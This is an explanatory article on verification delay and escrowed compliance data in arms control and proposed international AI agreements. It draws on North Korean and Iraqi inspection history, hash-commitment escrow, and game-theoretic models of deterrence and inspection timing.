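# Verification Delay and Escrowed Compliance Data in Arms Control and AI Agreements

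## Verification delay and escrowed data: the basic terms

Parties to an arms control treaty usually have to show one another that they are complying, and researchers who study possible agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) expect those agreements to require the same. The evidence often comes late. An inspector may arrive months after the event, or a government may report its activities once a year. *Verification delay* is the time between a regulated act and when the other side can check it. *Escrowed data* are compliance records that a party finalizes and preserves now and reveals later, under conditions both sides have agreed on. Much of the interest in escrow comes from the hope that it can make delay tolerable by preserving the evidence while keeping secrets hidden for a while.

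Talks between the United States and North Korea in 2018 and 2019 ran into the problem. On 7 October 2018 the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, met Kim Jong Un in Pyongyang and asked for a list of North Korea's nuclear sites and inventory. Kim refused and wanted a declaration ending the Korean War and the lifting of economic sanctions, according to the newspaper sources behind Asia News Network's *North Korea playing hardball with nuclear weapons list* (2018). US officials were insisting on a detailed written disclosure of warheads, production plants and missiles at the start of denuclearization. Kim objected that without a peace treaty this would amount to giving an enemy a list of targets, as Kile recounts in *North Korean–United States nuclear diplomacy*.

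Both positions make sense. Without a list, the Americans could not tell whether North Korea was giving up its whole arsenal or only the part they already knew about. But if North Korea handed over a list and the talks failed, the United States could have used it to plan an attack. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, proposed that North Korea commit to the complete list at the outset, in a form the United States could not read, and reveal it piece by piece as diplomacy progressed. This would have addressed one of several obstacles. By early February 2019 the US envoy had already softened the demand and would accept disclosure later, as Kile notes, but the Hanoi summit at the end of that month still collapsed, mainly over sanctions.

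A similar dispute could arise if a government asked an AI company in a rival country to show what the chips in its data center computed last month. A full answer would contain the company's models and code, and probably its customers' data.

### Who checks whom, and what they check

The *Prover* is the party trying to demonstrate its compliance. The *Verifier* is the party, or the body acting for it, that checks that compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses these terms for states and points out that some agreements give each state both roles at once. A state in that position would like to see its rival's records quickly and show its own slowly.

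Most verification starts from a *declaration*, the Prover's statement of what it has or has done. A declaration is *correct* if everything in it is true, and *complete* if it leaves nothing out. If the Prover has eleven weapon sites and lists only ten of them, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

Completeness is much harder to establish than correctness. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting a declared site, but to test completeness they have to satisfy themselves that something does not exist anywhere. Harack and colleagues describe only partial remedies. Verifiers can look for inconsistencies in what the Prover has told them. They can also track inputs whose quantity is known and finite, such as computing power. The more of the known chips' time the Prover can account for, the less remains for hidden work, although this method does not cover unknown chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues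 (2025) make the same distinction for AI in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The Verifier must check that the declared uses of large-scale computing obey the rules, and must separately rule out undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centers.

### Four moments and three intervals

Harack and colleagues observe that checking need not happen close in time to the thing it checks, and they separate four moments that a complex scheme may involve:

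1. the act, when the Prover carries out the activity that the rules cover;
2. the commitment, when the Prover gives the Verifier something that ties it to an account of what it did;
3. the check, when the Verifier is able to test that account;
4. the enforcement, when somebody acts on a violation, if there was one.

The *verification delay* is the time from an act to the check on it, and it has two parts. The *recording gap* runs from the act to the commitment, and during it the Prover can still choose which account of the act to commit to. The *disclosure delay* runs from the commitment to the check. The *response delay* comes after the verification delay and runs from the discovery of a violation to action against it.

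An older North Korean case has dates for all four. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civilian nuclear programs, took effect only on 10 April 1992. The agreement obliged it to declare its nuclear material, including any plutonium it had already separated from spent reactor fuel, a process called reprocessing. The dates below come from the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

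| Moment | What happened | Interval since the previous moment |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1990: North Korea reprocesses spent fuel | |
| Commitment | 4 May 1992: it submits its Initial Report to the IAEA; it says that it ran only one reprocessing campaign | Recording gap: 16 to 28 months |
| Check | May 1992: inspections begin; inconsistencies emerge in July | Disclosure delay: a few weeks at most |
| Enforcement | 1 April 1993: the IAEA's board finds North Korea in non-compliance and refers the case to the UN Security Council | Response delay: eight to nine months, counted from July |

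The last figure depends on when one starts counting. In July 1992 the inspectors had inconsistent numbers, which fell well short of proof. They asked for explanations, records and access to two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. The board eventually based its finding on North Korea's refusal to grant that access.

The disclosure delay was short because North Korea made an ordinary open declaration, with no escrow. If it had instead handed over an unreadable commitment on 4 May 1992 and promised to reveal the contents after a year, the recording gap would have been the same. But the inspectors would not have begun comparing the declaration with their samples until May 1993, a month after the board actually sent the case to the Security Council.

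Harack and colleagues trace verification delays to technical limits as well as political choices, so a delay can occur even if nobody wants one. For example, checking compliance with rules on AI models while the models are answering users may be infeasible at scale. Both sides may also want the check to happen in a specialized facility rather than on the Prover's own machines, so the data must first be moved there.

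The paper makes three claims about what the parties want. The Verifier generally wants short delays, because a violation can continue for as long as nobody can see it. The Prover may generally prefer longer ones, because holding its data in escrow eases its security concerns. Sometimes both may want a tight timetable, because parties who deal with each other repeatedly, and who can detect and answer a breach quickly, are more likely to sustain an agreement. These claims are hedged and rest on reasoning about incentives rather than on data. The dispute over the list of sites fits the first two well. The third requires a fast response as well as a fast check, and in 1992 the inspectors took about two months to find the problem, while the diplomacy took most of another year.

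The two preferences conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different intervals. The Verifier cares about the whole verification delay, while the Prover's security depends only on the disclosure delay, which determines when others can read the data. A long recording gap does little for an honest Prover as long as recording leaks nothing, which takes real engineering to ensure. So the parties can in principle agree to make the record immediately and negotiate only over when to open it.

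### Late collection and late disclosure

"Delayed verification" can mean either late collection or late disclosure. In late collection, nobody makes a reliable record at the time, and the Verifier later gathers whatever evidence is left. In late disclosure, a record exists from the start, but the Verifier has to wait to see it.

Late collection gives the Prover time to remove or hide evidence. The IAEA (1993) told the Security Council in an informal briefing that satellite pictures from the autumn of 1992 indicated that somebody at North Korea's Nyongbyon nuclear center was covering an apparent waste store with earth. The road to it had disappeared, and trees and shrubs had been newly planted. Inspectors who visited a second suspect building that September saw a single storey containing military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during construction had shown another storey underneath, which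 landscaping now hid.

Still, evidence can survive a long delay. Inspectors sampled North Korea's plutonium and waste about two years after the declared campaign. The waste pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared, the plutonium pointed to waste that it had not shown, and the analyses suggested several campaigns where it admitted to one. The inspectors could not establish whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Reprocessing produces about 200 cubic metres of waste for each kilogram of plutonium, according to the IAEA, and few regulated activities leave so much physical evidence. A computation may leave almost none. Once new work has overwritten a chip's memory, an inspector who examines the chip a month later will learn very little about what it was doing.

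Escrow only allows records that already exist to be disclosed late. An agreement that allows a long recording gap still has the problems of late collection, however good its escrow is, because escrow cannot supply records that nobody made.

### Hashes and commitments

Many escrow proposals rely on a standard cryptographic tool called a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. The method is public, and anyone who applies it to the same file gets the same fingerprint. Changing even one digit in the file produces a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its fingerprint or create two different files with the same fingerprint. Modern hashes are typically 256 or 512 bits long, and a 256-bit hash can be written in 64 characters. Philippe and colleagues imagine North Korean diplomats walking into the room with such a string on a piece of paper,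 which could represent every record of their country's nuclear and missile programs.

The Prover can keep its data and give the Verifier only a hash, which serves as a *commitment* that binds the Prover to the data without revealing them. *Opening* the commitment means handing over the data, so that the Verifier can compute the hash and compare it with the one it received earlier. If the two match, the data have not changed since the commitment. If the data are easy to guess, the Verifier could hash every likely version and look for a match, so the Prover adds a long random number to the data before hashing them. An arrangement of hashes called a Merkle tree also lets the Prover reveal one entry and keep the rest hidden.

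A match shows that the data have not changed, but not that they were true, because a false inventory can also be hashed. Harack and colleagues see this as the political danger of an unopened escrow, because its contents could be a lie and the built-in delay could hide the lie until much later. They would have the Prover reveal some of the contents during the delay, ideally entries picked at random or by the other side.

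### Three forms of escrow

In ordinary commerce, escrow means that a neutral party holds money or a deed until the buyer and seller have met their conditions. Under "key escrow", a US government proposal of the 1990s, custodians would have kept copies of the keys to encrypted calls so that the police could listen in. With escrowed compliance data, the parties set aside a record of conduct that one of them has agreed to answer for. Unlike key escrow, this gives nobody a standing ability to read that party's private communications.

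The record can be held in one of three ways. It can stay under seal on the Prover's own site, for example in a locked box that stores data from a camera or measuring instrument until inspectors next visit. The Verifier then relies on the seal and on being able to return to the site. The record can also go to a third party whom both sides trust not to lose it, leak it or release it early. When paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland gave up their weapons, the commission overseeing the process decided against publishing the inventory and said that the US State Department would hold the files in Washington, partly to avoid discouraging further disarmament, according to History News Network's *Northern Ireland's decommissioned arms to stay secret*. (The decision is in the commission's final report of 4 July 2011, available in CAIN's *Reports and Statements by the Independent International Commission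 on Decommissioning (IICD)*.) This case illustrates custody better than full escrow, which also needs agreed terms for opening the files. Finally, the Prover can keep the data itself and give the Verifier only a commitment. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design such a system for AI in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Devices on a data center's cables would hash the traffic going in and out, the Verifier would receive the hashes, and the Prover would store the traffic in case of a later *challenge*, a demand to open or account for a particular item. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies the idea to weapons, with a chain of commitments that follows each warhead through its life and allows periodic challenges.

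A Prover can protect its secrets by keeping the data itself, but the Verifier then depends on the Prover's storage. If the Prover deletes an inconvenient record, the Verifier can't recover it from the hash. Cankaya and colleagues therefore assume that the Prover must store everything behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires. If it doesn't, the Verifier can tell that something is missing but not what it was. Baker and colleagues mention that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, or the other parties can presume that the refusal hides one. Either approach would also work for missing records. The IAEA's board did something close to the first in 1993. For hash commitments, the rule would have to be set in advance and cover honest disk failures as well.

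## Why the verifier wants short delays

Detecting violations late creates two problems for the Verifier. The Prover may decide that cheating is worthwhile because it can enjoy the gains before anybody responds. The Verifier may also find out only after the Prover has finished what it set out to do. Deterrence can still work with a delay of months or even years if the parties care enough about their future dealings, but two weeks may be too long when the Verifier needs to stop a weapons program before it is complete.

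### Deterrence when punishment comes late

Game theorists usually study deterrence with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two states have promised to restrain themselves, and every month each either complies or cheats. If both comply, each gets a payoff R. If one cheats while the other, unaware, complies, the cheater gets a larger payoff T. If both cheat, each gets P, which is smaller than R. Cheating is always the better choice in a single month, but it may not be over many months, because a state that cheats now can lose the other's cooperation later.

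How much that later loss matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff one month away counts δ times as much as the same payoff today, a payoff two months away counts δ² times as much, and so on. δ can represent impatience or, as Harack and colleagues define it, the chance that the two sides will still be dealing with each other next month.

Suppose that a state can cheat for L months before the other side responds, and that from then on both cheat forever. L includes the verification delay and the response delay. A payoff of x in every month from now on is worth x/(1 − δ) today, so permanent compliance is worth

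R / (1 − δ).

Cheating brings T in each of the first L months and P in every month after that, which is worth

[T(1 − δ^L) + P·δ^L] / (1 − δ).

The state has no reason to cheat if compliance is worth at least as much. Multiplying both expressions by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the condition

δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

On the right, T − R is the cheater's monthly gain while nobody responds, and T − P is how much its payoff falls once somebody does. The left side shrinks as the delay grows.

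With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right side is 2/4, or one half. If δ is 0.9 a month, L can be at most 6 months, since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48. If δ is 0.98, L can be up to 34 months. The gap between the two discount rates is much larger over a year than over a month. A benefit a year away is worth 28 percent of the same benefit today if δ is 0.9, and 78 percent if δ is 0.98.

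The tolerable delay also depends on the temptation and how reliable the checks are. If the Verifier finds a violation with probability q and otherwise never finds it, the left side of the condition becomes q·δ^L.

| Case | Longest tolerable L at δ = 0.9 | Longest tolerable L at δ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5, every violation found | 6 months | 34 months |
| T = 9, every violation found | 2 months | 14 months |
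| T = 5, four violations in five found | 4 months | 23 months |

If the Verifier finds fewer than half of the violations in the T = 5 case, no delay is short enough to make up for the low detection rate.

These payoffs are invented, and no government knows its own δ, but the condition still shows how the quantities trade off against each other. It also assumes that the punishment never ends. If the injured side would forgive after a year, the cheater loses less and the tolerable delay is shorter. Slow diplomacy counts toward L just as slow inspection does. The response delay of eight to nine months in the North Korean case is by itself longer than the six months that a δ of 0.9 allows in the example.

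The condition also supports a remark by Harack and colleagues that faster detection and response push δ toward 1, because δ and L enter it only through δ^L. Halving the delay has the same effect as replacing δ with its square root. At δ = 0.9, this is equivalent to facing a rival whose δ is about 0.95. This matters in practice because a Verifier can negotiate an inspection schedule but can do very little about a rival government's patience.

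### The race against breakout

The deterrence condition assumes that a cheat falls back to P once the other side responds. This is reasonable if each month of cheating brings a little extra advantage, but not if the cheating ends in a nuclear weapon that nobody can then take away.

Suppose that the violator's *breakout time*, the time it needs to turn the violation into a decisive result, is shorter than L. After breakout it gets W every month, and W is larger than R. Cheating now brings T for a while and then W, and both are better than R, so it beats compliance at every value of δ. If W is also larger than T, a patient state is more tempted than an impatient one. The threat of later punishment has stopped working, and what the Verifier needs instead is

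verification delay + response delay < breakout time.

Harack and colleagues note that estimates of breakout time therefore affect how often inspections must take place for an agreement to be politically acceptable.

The IAEA has made the most developed attempt to put numbers on this race. Its standard safeguards agreement of 1972 aims at "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and at deterring diversion by the risk of early detection, so it rests on both arguments. The agreement left its key terms undefined. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that a group of technical advisers proposed values for them in 1977, which the agency accepted as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

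A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The *conversion time* is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) assumes that the state already has all the necessary plants, has tested the processes and has finished the non-nuclear parts. Its estimate leaves out transport to the plant and final assembly. The timeliness goals in the last column are the ones Cochran quotes from an earlier edition of the glossary.

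| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides or other unirradiated compounds and mixtures | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

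The goals determine how often inspectors come. A state could remove material the day after they leave, so a sudden diversion can go unnoticed for as long as the gap between visits. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010) describes the routine at German stores for spent reactor fuel. Inspectors take a full inventory once a year and visit every three months, mainly to check a random sample of the seals on the casks. The quarterly visits match the three-month goal for irradiated fuel. The IAEA may accept longer gaps in a state that it has concluded has no undeclared nuclear materials or activities, presumably because the state would first have to build the plants needed for conversion, and the conversion times do not include that construction.

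Cochran, a critic of the goals, thought the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal was realistic. By his reconstruction, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. He was puzzled that the goal for the same material was a month, since a state could finish its weapon parts before the next inspection. He added that limited resources and resistance from member states made inspections even less frequent than the goals required.

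His other, more serious objection is that even if inspectors noticed a diversion of metal within days, there would not be enough time for the IAEA's staff to write a report, for its board to take the matter to the Security Council, and for diplomatic pressure to have any effect. More frequent inspections cannot solve this. For weapon-usable metal, the better hope is to lengthen the breakout time by keeping stocks small or in a less convenient form, as the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did for enriched uranium.

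American officials' general test for arms control treaties involves the same race. In testimony that Harack and colleagues quote, US secretary of state George Shultz told Congress in 1988 that there is no such thing as "absolute, 100 percent verification". He asked senators to accept the treaty on intermediate-range missiles because its successive layers of procedures were good enough. The Baker-Nitze test, named after James Baker, a later secretary of state, and the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, addresses what counts as good enough. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*, American verifiers traditionally ask whether they could detect militarily significant violations, individually or together, in time to respond appropriately. US officials call verification that meets this standard *effective*.

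Under this test, the permissible delay depends on what a violation could achieve. When each superpower had some 30,000 warheads, a few hidden ones would hardly have changed the balance, so the United States could tolerate discovering them late. In a country that has promised to have no nuclear weapons, one warhead changes a great deal. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) carried a stricter version of the test, based on whether timely remedies could *reverse* the damage from a violation. A state can respond to a rival's extra missiles by building its own, but the rival still has the extra missiles.

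Good inspectors alone cannot meet either version. George Perkovich and James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2010), argued that even with perfect verification, a state that chose to break the rules would still have to be deterred and defeated. They agreed with the verification specialist Patricia Lewis that verification has historically worked much better than enforcement. If so, a Verifier that has already cut its verification delay to a month may gain more by agreeing with its allies in advance on how to respond than by shortening the delay to a week.

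### Choosing when to inspect

Inspections cost money and disturb the Prover's work, so a Verifier usually gets fewer than it wants. It can still shorten the delay by choosing the dates well.

The mathematics of this problem grew out of machine maintenance. As *Imperfect Inspection Games* recounts, Derman studied a machine that breaks down at an unpredictable time, where both the checks and the undetected breakdowns cost money. Diamond then replaced the machine with an operator who chooses when to violate the rules. In Diamond's game, published in 1982, the inspector tries to minimize the time between violation and detection, while the violator tries to maximize it.

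Avenhaus and Krieger work out a version for nuclear plants. In its simplest form, a full inventory at the end of the year reveals any violation, and one inspection earlier in the year reveals any violation already under way. The violator must choose a starting date in advance, without knowing the inspection date.

If the inspector announces the date, the best choice is the middle of the year. The violator can then start on 1 January or just after the inspection, and gets six months either way. Any other announced date gives the violator a longer period either before or after the inspection.

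The inspector can do better by drawing the date at random, though not with all dates equally likely. Let t be the fraction of the year that has passed. The inspector draws a number u between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and inspects at

t = 1 − e^(−u).

A draw of 0 means an inspection on 1 January, 0.5 means late May, and 1 means the second half of August. The inspector never comes later, because by then the inventory is close enough.

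Under this rule the probability that the inspection has taken place by time s is F(s) = −ln(1 − s). If a violator starts at time s and the inspection is already over, it has the rest of the year, 1 − s. If the inspection is still to come at time t, it has t − s. Weighting each possibility by its probability gives an average time to detection of

(1 − s)·F(s) + ∫ (t − s)/(1 − t) dt,

where the integral runs from s to 1 − 1/e. The integral equals (1 − s)(1 − F(s)) − (1 − 1/e − s), and when one adds the two terms everything cancels except 1/e. So the violator can expect 1/e of a year, about 4.4 months, whatever starting date it picks up to August, and less if it starts later. The inspector cannot improve on this, because the violator has a random strategy of its own that secures the same average. It starts on 1 January with a probability of 37 percent and otherwise at a random time before late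 August.

Surprise therefore reduces the expected delay from 6 months to 4.4 without adding inspections. With two surprise inspections a year, the expected delay falls to about 2.6 months, compared with 4 months for two announced inspections at equal intervals. Much of the benefit comes from the inspector's freedom to choose any date. If a single surprise inspection can take place only at the end of a quarter, which is easier to organize, the expected delay is 5.5 months.

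More thorough inspections can substitute for more frequent ones. Avenhaus and Krieger give the example of a spent-fuel store where visits take place at the ends of quarters. To achieve an expected delay of six months, an inspector can check 84 seals in one visit, 50 in each of two, or 46 in each of three. The single visit is cheapest under their simple cost model.

All this depends on the violator having to commit to a date in advance. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) studies a sequential game, in which the violator can observe inspections before deciding when to act. Surprise has no value in this game if there is one perfect inspection a year. The violator can toss a coin on 1 January and either start at once or wait until the inspectors have left. If they come at time t, the violation goes undetected for t years in the first case and 1 − t years in the second. The average is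 half a year whatever the value of t, so the inspector may as well announce a visit for the middle of the year.

Surprise inspections also make it harder to hide missing material. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing nuclear material from another plant for the duration of an inspection and replacing missing fuel with dummies. Both are much easier when a plant knows when the inspectors are coming. Some fuel plants therefore accept random inspections at short notice and rules on how long items must stay available to inspectors.

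An average delay of 4.4 months is a sensible target if the aim is deterrence, since the violator weighs its expected gains. But the average can be misleading in a race. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish games in which earlier detection is always better from *critical time* games, in which the inspector wins only by detecting the violation within a fixed time. The idea of critical time comes from the IAEA's conversion times.

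If a violation must be detected within three months, one surprise inspection a year can guarantee at most a one-in-three chance of success. The violator can start at the beginning of any of the first three quarters, and a single inspection can catch only one of these three violations in time. The inspector achieves the one-in-three chance by picking the end of one of those quarters at random. Two inspections raise the chance to two in three. With three, the inspector can come at the end of each of those quarters and is certain to succeed, even if the dates are public. Random timing is thus useful when there are too few inspections. A Verifier that can inspect once in every critical period does not need surprise to detect violations in time, although it may still want it to prevent concealment.

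A limited chance of early detection may still deter cheating. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) combines the two arguments in a single game, with a critical time for detection and a Prover who complies if cheating offers a smaller expected gain. Given a two-in-three chance of avoiding early detection, a state that badly wants a weapon might cheat, but one that would suffer badly if detected early might not.

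### When later evidence works better

So far a bad result has always meant a violation, but real evidence is often noisier. Measurements of nuclear material fluctuate, for example, so an honest plant can appear to have lost some. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed that noise can make longer delays better than short ones.

They compared three changes to a repeated partnership: lowering the interest rate, which is equivalent to making the partners more patient; shortening the time each partner must keep to a decision; and shortening the delay before accumulated information reaches them. All three have the same effect if the partners can observe each other perfectly, which agrees with the remark by Harack and colleagues that speed works like patience. When they observe each other imperfectly, more patience still helps cooperation, but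 faster reporting makes it harder if the interest rate is low.

The reason is that false alarms reduce the payoff from cooperation. With the earlier payoffs, a month of cheating gains T − R = 2. Suppose that each month's evidence looks bad in 10 percent of honest months and 50 percent of months with cheating. If the parties see it every month, cheating raises the risk of punishment by 40 percentage points. To offset a gain of 2, the punishment, such as a suspension of cooperation, must lower the cheater's payoff by 5. Honest parties also suffer this punishment in one month out of ten, which lowers their payoff by an average of 0.5 a month.

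Now suppose that the evidence comes out every two months and the parties punish only if both months look bad. Ignoring the discounting within the two months, the figures change as follows:

| Evidence released | Risk of punishment if honest | Risk after one month of cheating | Punishment needed | Cost of false alarms per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 10% | 50% | 5 | 0.50 |
| Every two months | 1% | 5% | 50 | 0.25 |
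| Every three months | 0.1% | 0.5% | 500 | 0.17 |

Longer batches lose less cooperation to false alarms, but they need much heavier punishments. The heaviest punishment available is to end cooperation for good, a loss of at most (R − P)/(1 − δ). This limit is 100 for the patient pair (δ = 0.98) and 20 for the impatient pair (δ = 0.9). The patient pair can therefore use batches of two months but not three, while the impatient pair has to look at the evidence every month. The result therefore depends on a low interest rate.

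Batching also depends on the Prover not knowing how the evidence is turning out. If the Prover can see that the first month looked clean, it can cheat in the second without risk, because the parties punish only two bad months in a row. The evidence therefore has to stay hidden from both sides, and agreeing to react late is not enough. Most escrowed compliance data would fail this requirement, because a Prover that keeps its own records knows what they contain and can often guess how the Verifier will read them. Batching is more promising when the uncertainty comes from the Verifier's own measurements, such as samples it takes away and analyzes later.

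Batching is useless against a decisive violation. In the two-month scheme, a single month of cheating has a 95 percent chance of going unpunished. The scheme deters only because the cheat has a 5 percent chance of being punished and losing a future it values. A state that has finished a weapon by the time the evidence comes out may no longer have much to fear from punishment. Delay also uses up the time that the Verifier would need to intervene.

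The IAEA's treatment of slow and sudden diversion fits this distinction. To detect a *protracted* diversion, in which a state removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity, inspectors can evaluate the material balance over a whole accounting period, often about a year. To detect an *abrupt* diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, the agency relies on interim inspections and sets its timeliness goals in months.

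## Why the inspected party wants longer delays

A state that is complying with an agreement may still have much to lose from an inspection. Inspectors checking that a military base has no banned missiles will also see how the base is guarded and what else it contains. An honest Prover therefore has reasons to keep inspectors out or delay their access, although delay does little to protect some secrets.

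### Transparency against security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models the problem as a bargain between two states over something both want, such as territory or influence. In every period, the Verifier either proposes a split or takes an action that uses up resources, which could be an attack, sanctions or an arms buildup of its own. The Prover decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can secretly invest in weapons. If the investment succeeds, both sides know at once. If it fails, the Verifier detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when the Prover is open. The Verifier can see everything in the game except the Prover's decision to invest, and there are no false alarms.

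A deal has to meet two requirements. Under the *transparency requirement*, τ must be high enough to make secret arming a bad bet. The *security requirement* puts a ceiling on τ, because monitoring also teaches the Verifier things that would help it in a war. If it learns enough, it will do better by attacking than by honoring the deal. In slightly simplified notation, the ceiling is the highest τ at which

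1 + δ·W(τ) + C ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The right side is the value of everything in dispute, at 1 per period. W(τ) is what a war would be worth to the Verifier while the Prover is open to inspection, and C is the payoff the Prover could expect if it shut the inspectors out and armed openly. The 1 on the left is the value of the current period, which the two sides divide before either can break the deal.

Suppose δ = 0.9, which makes everything in dispute worth 10, and C = 2.9. Then W can be at most (10 − 1 − 2.9)/0.9, or about 6.8. If war would be worth 4 to a Verifier without inside knowledge, inspections that raise this to 6 are safe enough, but raising it to 7 is not, because no split of the 10 would then give both sides as much as they could get by breaking the deal.

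No level of monitoring is acceptable to both sides if the transparency requirement is a τ above the security ceiling. If the Verifier needs a 60 percent chance of detection and the ceiling is 50 percent, any deal is either unverifiable or unsafe. If monitoring revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat. The Verifier could make compliance worthwhile with a better offer, and with perfect monitoring it would be no worse off militarily than without an agreement. The result for the race against breakout was bleaker because the reward for compliance was fixed.

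The model does not include a disclosure delay, but adding one would affect both requirements. Older information is less useful in a war, so W falls and the ceiling rises. A delay also gives the Prover more time to profit from cheating, so the Verifier needs a higher τ to deter it. Delay therefore helps only if the information loses its military value faster than its value as evidence.

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq, the Cold War and the years between the world wars. Between the wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They could not agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. In 1932 the British Admiralty objected that inspections might show that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level". British ministers also worried that France would stop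 believing Britain's promise to defend it.

These cases fit the theory well, although the authors chose them and had to judge from documents how severe each side thought the tradeoff was. The cases were important, since the arms races involved account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But that share does not measure how often the tradeoff prevented a deal that the parties would otherwise have made.

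### Iraq and the UN inspectors

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sent a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check. Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years. It later turned out that Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on later research in captured Iraqi records, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspections because he feared for his regime and his life. They reject the common explanation that he wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him at the time. The CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so a thorough inspection had to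 include them, but he also lived there. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and protecting Saddam. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

High-level US officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that regime security could also explain it. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the tradeoff, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and the 2003 war would not have happened. The first claim seems too strong, because a government that intends to restart its weapons programs has another reason to dislike permanent inspectors.

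Delay would have solved only part of Saddam's problem. If he kept moving, week-old information about where he slept would have been useless to an assassin, but information about a palace's layout or his bodyguards' methods would have stayed useful for as long as he relied on them. Delaying the visits themselves would also have brought back the problems of late collection.

### What delay protects

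The position of a mobile missile launcher is the clearest example of information that loses its sensitivity. An attacker needs to know where the launcher is now, but a Verifier that only wants to count launchers can use last month's positions if they are accurate and the Prover committed to them at the time. The emptiness of British storerooms was a similar secret, because it would have mattered much less once Britain had refilled them. How badly a government needs a deal is sensitive mainly until it signs the deal. An AI company may want to hide a new model's existence and abilities, but only until it releases the model.

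Other information stays sensitive. A weapon design can still help another country build the weapon decades later. Customers expect a company to keep their data private indefinitely. A training method gives a company an advantage for as long as it uses the method and its rivals do not. Waiting a year to give the Verifier such information only postpones the harm to the Prover by a year.

Protecting secrets of this kind requires limits on what the Prover discloses at all. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but later concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. According to Coe and Vaynman, the 1987 treaty became possible after negotiators narrowed the inspections. American officials devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing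 the design of the permitted ones. The corresponding idea for AI is to check the data inside an isolated computer system that releases only the result.

Harack and colleagues explain that the severity of the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond what it needs to, and what the Verifier's spies already know. If the Verifier already knows everything an inspection might accidentally reveal, the Prover gains nothing by delaying the inspection.

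Some records become harmless with age individually but stay sensitive as a collection. One old launcher position reveals little, but a year of them may show the routes that launchers usually take. Similarly, a long record of what a company's chips were doing could reveal how it trains its models. The location of a data center or a weapons plant also stays sensitive, because the building cannot move. For this reason, Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist revealing where all their AI chips are. North Korea's objection to handing over a list of targets would likewise have stopped applying only if its relations with the United States improved, no matter how long the delay.

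A single delay for all escrowed data would therefore be a poor compromise. The parties could set a separate release date for each type of record, based on how long it stays sensitive, and keep permanently sensitive information out of the disclosed data.

### Two delays that states negotiated

The first example is a very short delay. Plants that enrich uranium with gas centrifuges keep the machines in rooms called cascade halls. Inspectors need to enter these halls to check that the plant is not making highly enriched uranium, but the centrifuge technology is sensitive. The Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which ran from November 1980 to March 1983, brought together the IAEA, the European inspectorate Euratom and six countries: the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia. According to *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*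 (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006), the plant operators agreed to let inspectors into the halls within two hours, even on unannounced visits.

The two-hour delay probably helps by giving staff time to cover equipment or put documents away before the inspectors see them, since centrifuge designs are just as sensitive two hours later. Two hours matter little to the Verifier, given the IAEA's one-month timeliness goal. But a dishonest operator could use the same two hours to remove evidence. To detect a different violation, the secret production of extra low-enriched uranium, Boyer and colleagues proposed cameras that the IAEA could switch on when it announced an inspection. These would record any attempt to remove undeclared cylinders of uranium before the inspectors arrived.

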